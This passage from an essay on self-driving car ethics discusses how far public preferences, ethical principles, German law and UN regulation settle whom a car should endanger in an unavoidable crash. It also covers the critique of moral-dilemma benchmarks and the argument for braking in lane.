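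### Public preferences as evidence

If public preferences are evidence but don't settle what a machine should do, we need a way to decide which of them to trust. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose one in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They think it would be wrong simply to follow the public, which would probably favour its own ethnic group if surveyed. They also think it would be wrong to ignore the public, partly because moral theories rest on intuitions too, usually those of a few philosophers. Leaving the decision to each car's owner would not work either. In research they cite, 76% of respondents preferred cars that save the most lives, but on a 100-point scale their willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them was only 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect them and their families.

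Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect data on what the public thinks about the decision.
2. Screen the data. Discard answers that depend on wording or mood, and check that the sample represents the population.
3. Compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories, and reject any preference that most of the theories reject.
4. Turn the result into a policy and submit it to the democratic process.

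They try this out on preferences about self-driving cars. The table simplifies their discussion, and its last column gives the strictest reading of Kant's idea that everyone has equal dignity.

| Preference for sparing | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Strict equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people | Supports | Supports | Rejects |
| Women | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Younger people | Supports | Supports if the age gap is large | Rejects |
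| Non-disabled people | Depends on how disability affects well-being | May support if the disability is very severe | Rejects |

The contractualist entries come from asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the accident. Suppose there are five people in one lane and one in the other. Someone who could be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the car spares the larger group, but only 1/2 if it tosses a coin, so they would want the car to save the most people. They would gain nothing by favouring women, since they might turn out to be a man. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that numbers should probably count and sex should not, and that age and disability need more deliberation.

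The procedure's reliability depends on how well it screens people's preferences. Savulescu and colleagues judge the Moral Machine data fairly robust, partly because different demographic groups gave similar answers. But Bigman and Gray found that most people choose to treat others equally regardless of age and sex when given that option, so the Moral Machine preferences based on age and sex are hardly robust.

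Savulescu and colleagues also suggest using behaviour, including behaviour in virtual reality, to correct what people say in surveys. In the footbridge case, a large majority of survey respondents oppose pushing the man, but this correction could produce a majority in favour, even if some of the people who pushed him thought it was wrong.

The procedure gives no clear answer when theories disagree. Two theories favour counting lives and one does not, so the result could change if the panel included another egalitarian theory. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no recipe for such cases, and a later article, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, leaves open how to decide whether to revise a theory or an intuition. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, in a 2025 book on self-driving cars, propose human rights as a tie-breaker, which would count against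 weighing age. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, replies that this may add no new moral reason, because a Kantian theory already forbids such discrimination. If so, the tie-breaker would count the Kantian theory twice.

*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an attempt to automate moral deliberation. In its 20-step procedure, language models record where intuitions conflict with principles and how they resolve the conflict. The stated purpose is to let people inspect and challenge the models' reasons, not to establish moral truth.

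### Principles that need facts

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, give data a narrower role. They argue that ethical principles alone determine what would make an action right, and observation determines only whether the action meets that condition. They express an action as a plan of the form "if C, then do A". Under one of their principles, a plan is acceptable only if the agent can rationally believe it is possible for everyone to whom C applies to do A while C still holds when the agent does A.

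For example, suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren whenever it would save time, even on the way to lunch. If every ambulance driver did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save any time. Whether they would ignore sirens is a factual question that researchers could help answer with a survey, without asking anyone whether the plan is wrong. If they would, the plan fails.

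The test resembles the universalization that Levine and colleagues found in some people's judgements, but Kim and colleagues use it as a standard rather than a description. To settle which rule to universalize, they require C to contain the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act, so John can't pass the test by adding that his name is John. With a machine, the relevant agent is the software's designer.

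Local customs can also enter the calculation as facts. In some places, drivers pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere, this would surprise other drivers and might cause a crash. The principle of doing the most good can therefore permit the manoeuvre in one country and forbid it in another, without implying that right and wrong differ between the two.

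The scheme avoids the step from "is" to "ought", but it has trouble with the collisions in the simulator. Another of its principles forbids plans that the agent must believe to be incompatible with other people's legitimate plans, such as their plans to stay alive. Kim and colleagues apply it to a driver who can brake for a pedestrian only by risking a crash with the car behind. Braking passes the test because the car behind *might* stop in time, and not braking fails because the driver would certainly hit the pedestrian. But the test requires only that a good outcome be possible, so braking would pass even if a deadly crash were 95% likely. And if there is a person in each lane and the car is certain to hit one of them, neither option passes. The principle of doing the most good can't decide between them, because it ranks only options that have passed the other tests.

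### Germany's rule against weighing age

Germany has already decided by law that cars must not copy one of the strongest preferences in this research. An ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), in June 2017, a month before the Osnabrück press release. The commission gave human life the highest priority but prohibited classifying people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton. The law firm Bird & Bird reported that the government adopted an action plan that August to implement the commission's rules.

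In March 2021 the government sent parliament a bill on autonomous driving, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It required these cars to have an accident-avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce harm,
- takes into account the importance of what is at stake when some harm is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority, and
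- does not weigh people by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering someone's life.

Hölzer describes the Act of 2021 in the same terms.

The third requirement conflicts with what people do in experiments. About 90% of drivers in the second Osnabrück study spared a child rather than an adult. A car that obeyed the law and ignored age would spare the child only about half the time.

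It is less clear that the law conflicts with what people judge to be right. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents (61.1%, as cited by Hölzer) wanted cars to treat people of all ages equally, although most Moral Machine visitors who used the sliders did not. The law also does not prove that weighing age is wrong, because a parliament's ban, like a survey result, is an "is" rather than an "ought". But the law has a kind of authority that survey results lack, since voters can replace the legislators who passed it.

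The requirements leave some important questions open. They do not say whether a car may hit one person to save five. They may also pull against each other. Suppose a collision at a certain speed would kill 30% of 75-year-olds but only 10% of 25-year-olds. A system that ignored age would hit each about equally often, for an average risk of death of 20%. It could halve that by always steering towards the younger person, but it would then be using a personal characteristic to reduce harm. The wording doesn't clearly settle whether this counts as weighing people by age. (It would also favour the old, contrary to most people's choices.)

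Equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment either. Hölzer points out that sensors detect small bodies less easily, so a car whose software values everyone equally may still be more dangerous to children.

### Whether dilemmas can test a machine

The Osnabrück researchers and the Moral Machine team collected people's choices in dilemmas. Other researchers use such data as a benchmark, a dataset paired with a measure of how well a system performs on it. LaCroix argues that this is a category mistake because dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. Philosophers change a dilemma's details until people's intuitions shift, and then look for an explanation of the shift. This method can help explain the intuitions people have, but it doesn't provide correct answers to score a machine against. A high score on the Moral Machine data shows only that a system agrees with the average visitor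 to its website.

The history of the trolley problem gives LaCroix some support. Thomson argued in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley, but Hölzer notes that she abandoned this view in 2008. If a developer had used her current view as the correct answer in a test, a machine that passed in 2007 would have failed in 2008 for giving the same answer.

But some cases in this literature do have a right answer. Foot's argument depends on it being clearly wrong for the judge to frame an innocent man. A test can also reveal errors when the right answer is unknown. If a machine approves of pushing the man when his name is Frank and disapproves when it is Fred, it has made a mistake whichever verdict is correct. This use of dilemmas is close to how LaCroix says philosophers use them, and he accepts that they have appropriate uses in machine ethics.

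Another reply comes from people who think there are no moral facts beyond human attitudes. For them, agreement with a large survey may be the best available measure of ethical behaviour. LaCroix grants this but says it misses his point, which is that researchers measure social acceptance and then present it as ethics. A manufacturer could, for example, call its car "ethical" because the car's choices match a survey. This objection has less force against developers who report exactly what they measured, and it doesn't apply where a legislature has set the standard. German law requires a car to ignore age, for instance, and a simulated choice between a boy and a man could test whether it does.

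### Braking instead of choosing

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, argues that a car in danger of crashing should normally brake and stay in its lane. Current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, sex or status, and sometimes can't even count the people in front of them. The result of swerving is also much less certain than in a thought experiment.

Suppose that braking would leave a pedestrian with a 20% risk of death. Swerving would save him, but there may be an undetected cyclist in the next lane, and if she is there, the swerve has an 80% chance of killing her. If the chance that she is there is 10%, swerving carries an 8% risk of death and looks better than braking. If the chance is 40%, the risk is 32% and braking looks better. A car that can't tell these two situations apart has no good basis for swerving.

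International rules already reflect this caution. Hölzer describes a United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, which take over the driving but may ask a person to resume control. It allows a car using such a system to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, doesn't cause a collision with another road user, and doesn't force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard. Steering into one person to save five would break the second condition. The drivers in the simulator had to make this kind of choice because their cars had no brakes.

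Hölzer also argues that most real dilemmas would probably begin with somebody breaking the law. Swerving would then shift the danger from the person who caused it to someone who had done nothing wrong. This argument is persuasive when the person who caused the danger is a reckless adult, but much less so when it is a toddler who runs into the road.

The main reply is that braking will sometimes not be enough. Savulescu and colleagues imagine a woman who pushes a pram into the road too late for the car to stop. A car that always stays in its lane hits them both, even if swerving would endanger only one person beside the road. That policy may be right, but it is a moral decision that the car's designers made in advance. Paulo and Kirchmair add that simplified cases help people think about such decisions, much as a laboratory removes distractions from an experiment. Hölzer's argument is also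 provisional. He recommends braking only until cars can manage the uncertainties of swerving, so better sensors would weaken his case.

Cars also distribute risk when no crash is imminent, for instance by how fast they pass a school or how much room they leave a cyclist. Hölzer warns that a system that reduces crashes overall could still shift danger from passengers to people outside the car. Suppose a software update cuts annual deaths in a city from 100 to 80 but raises deaths among pedestrians and cyclists from 40 to 55. Neither better brakes nor 40 million answers about whom to hit would settle whether the city should accept the update.
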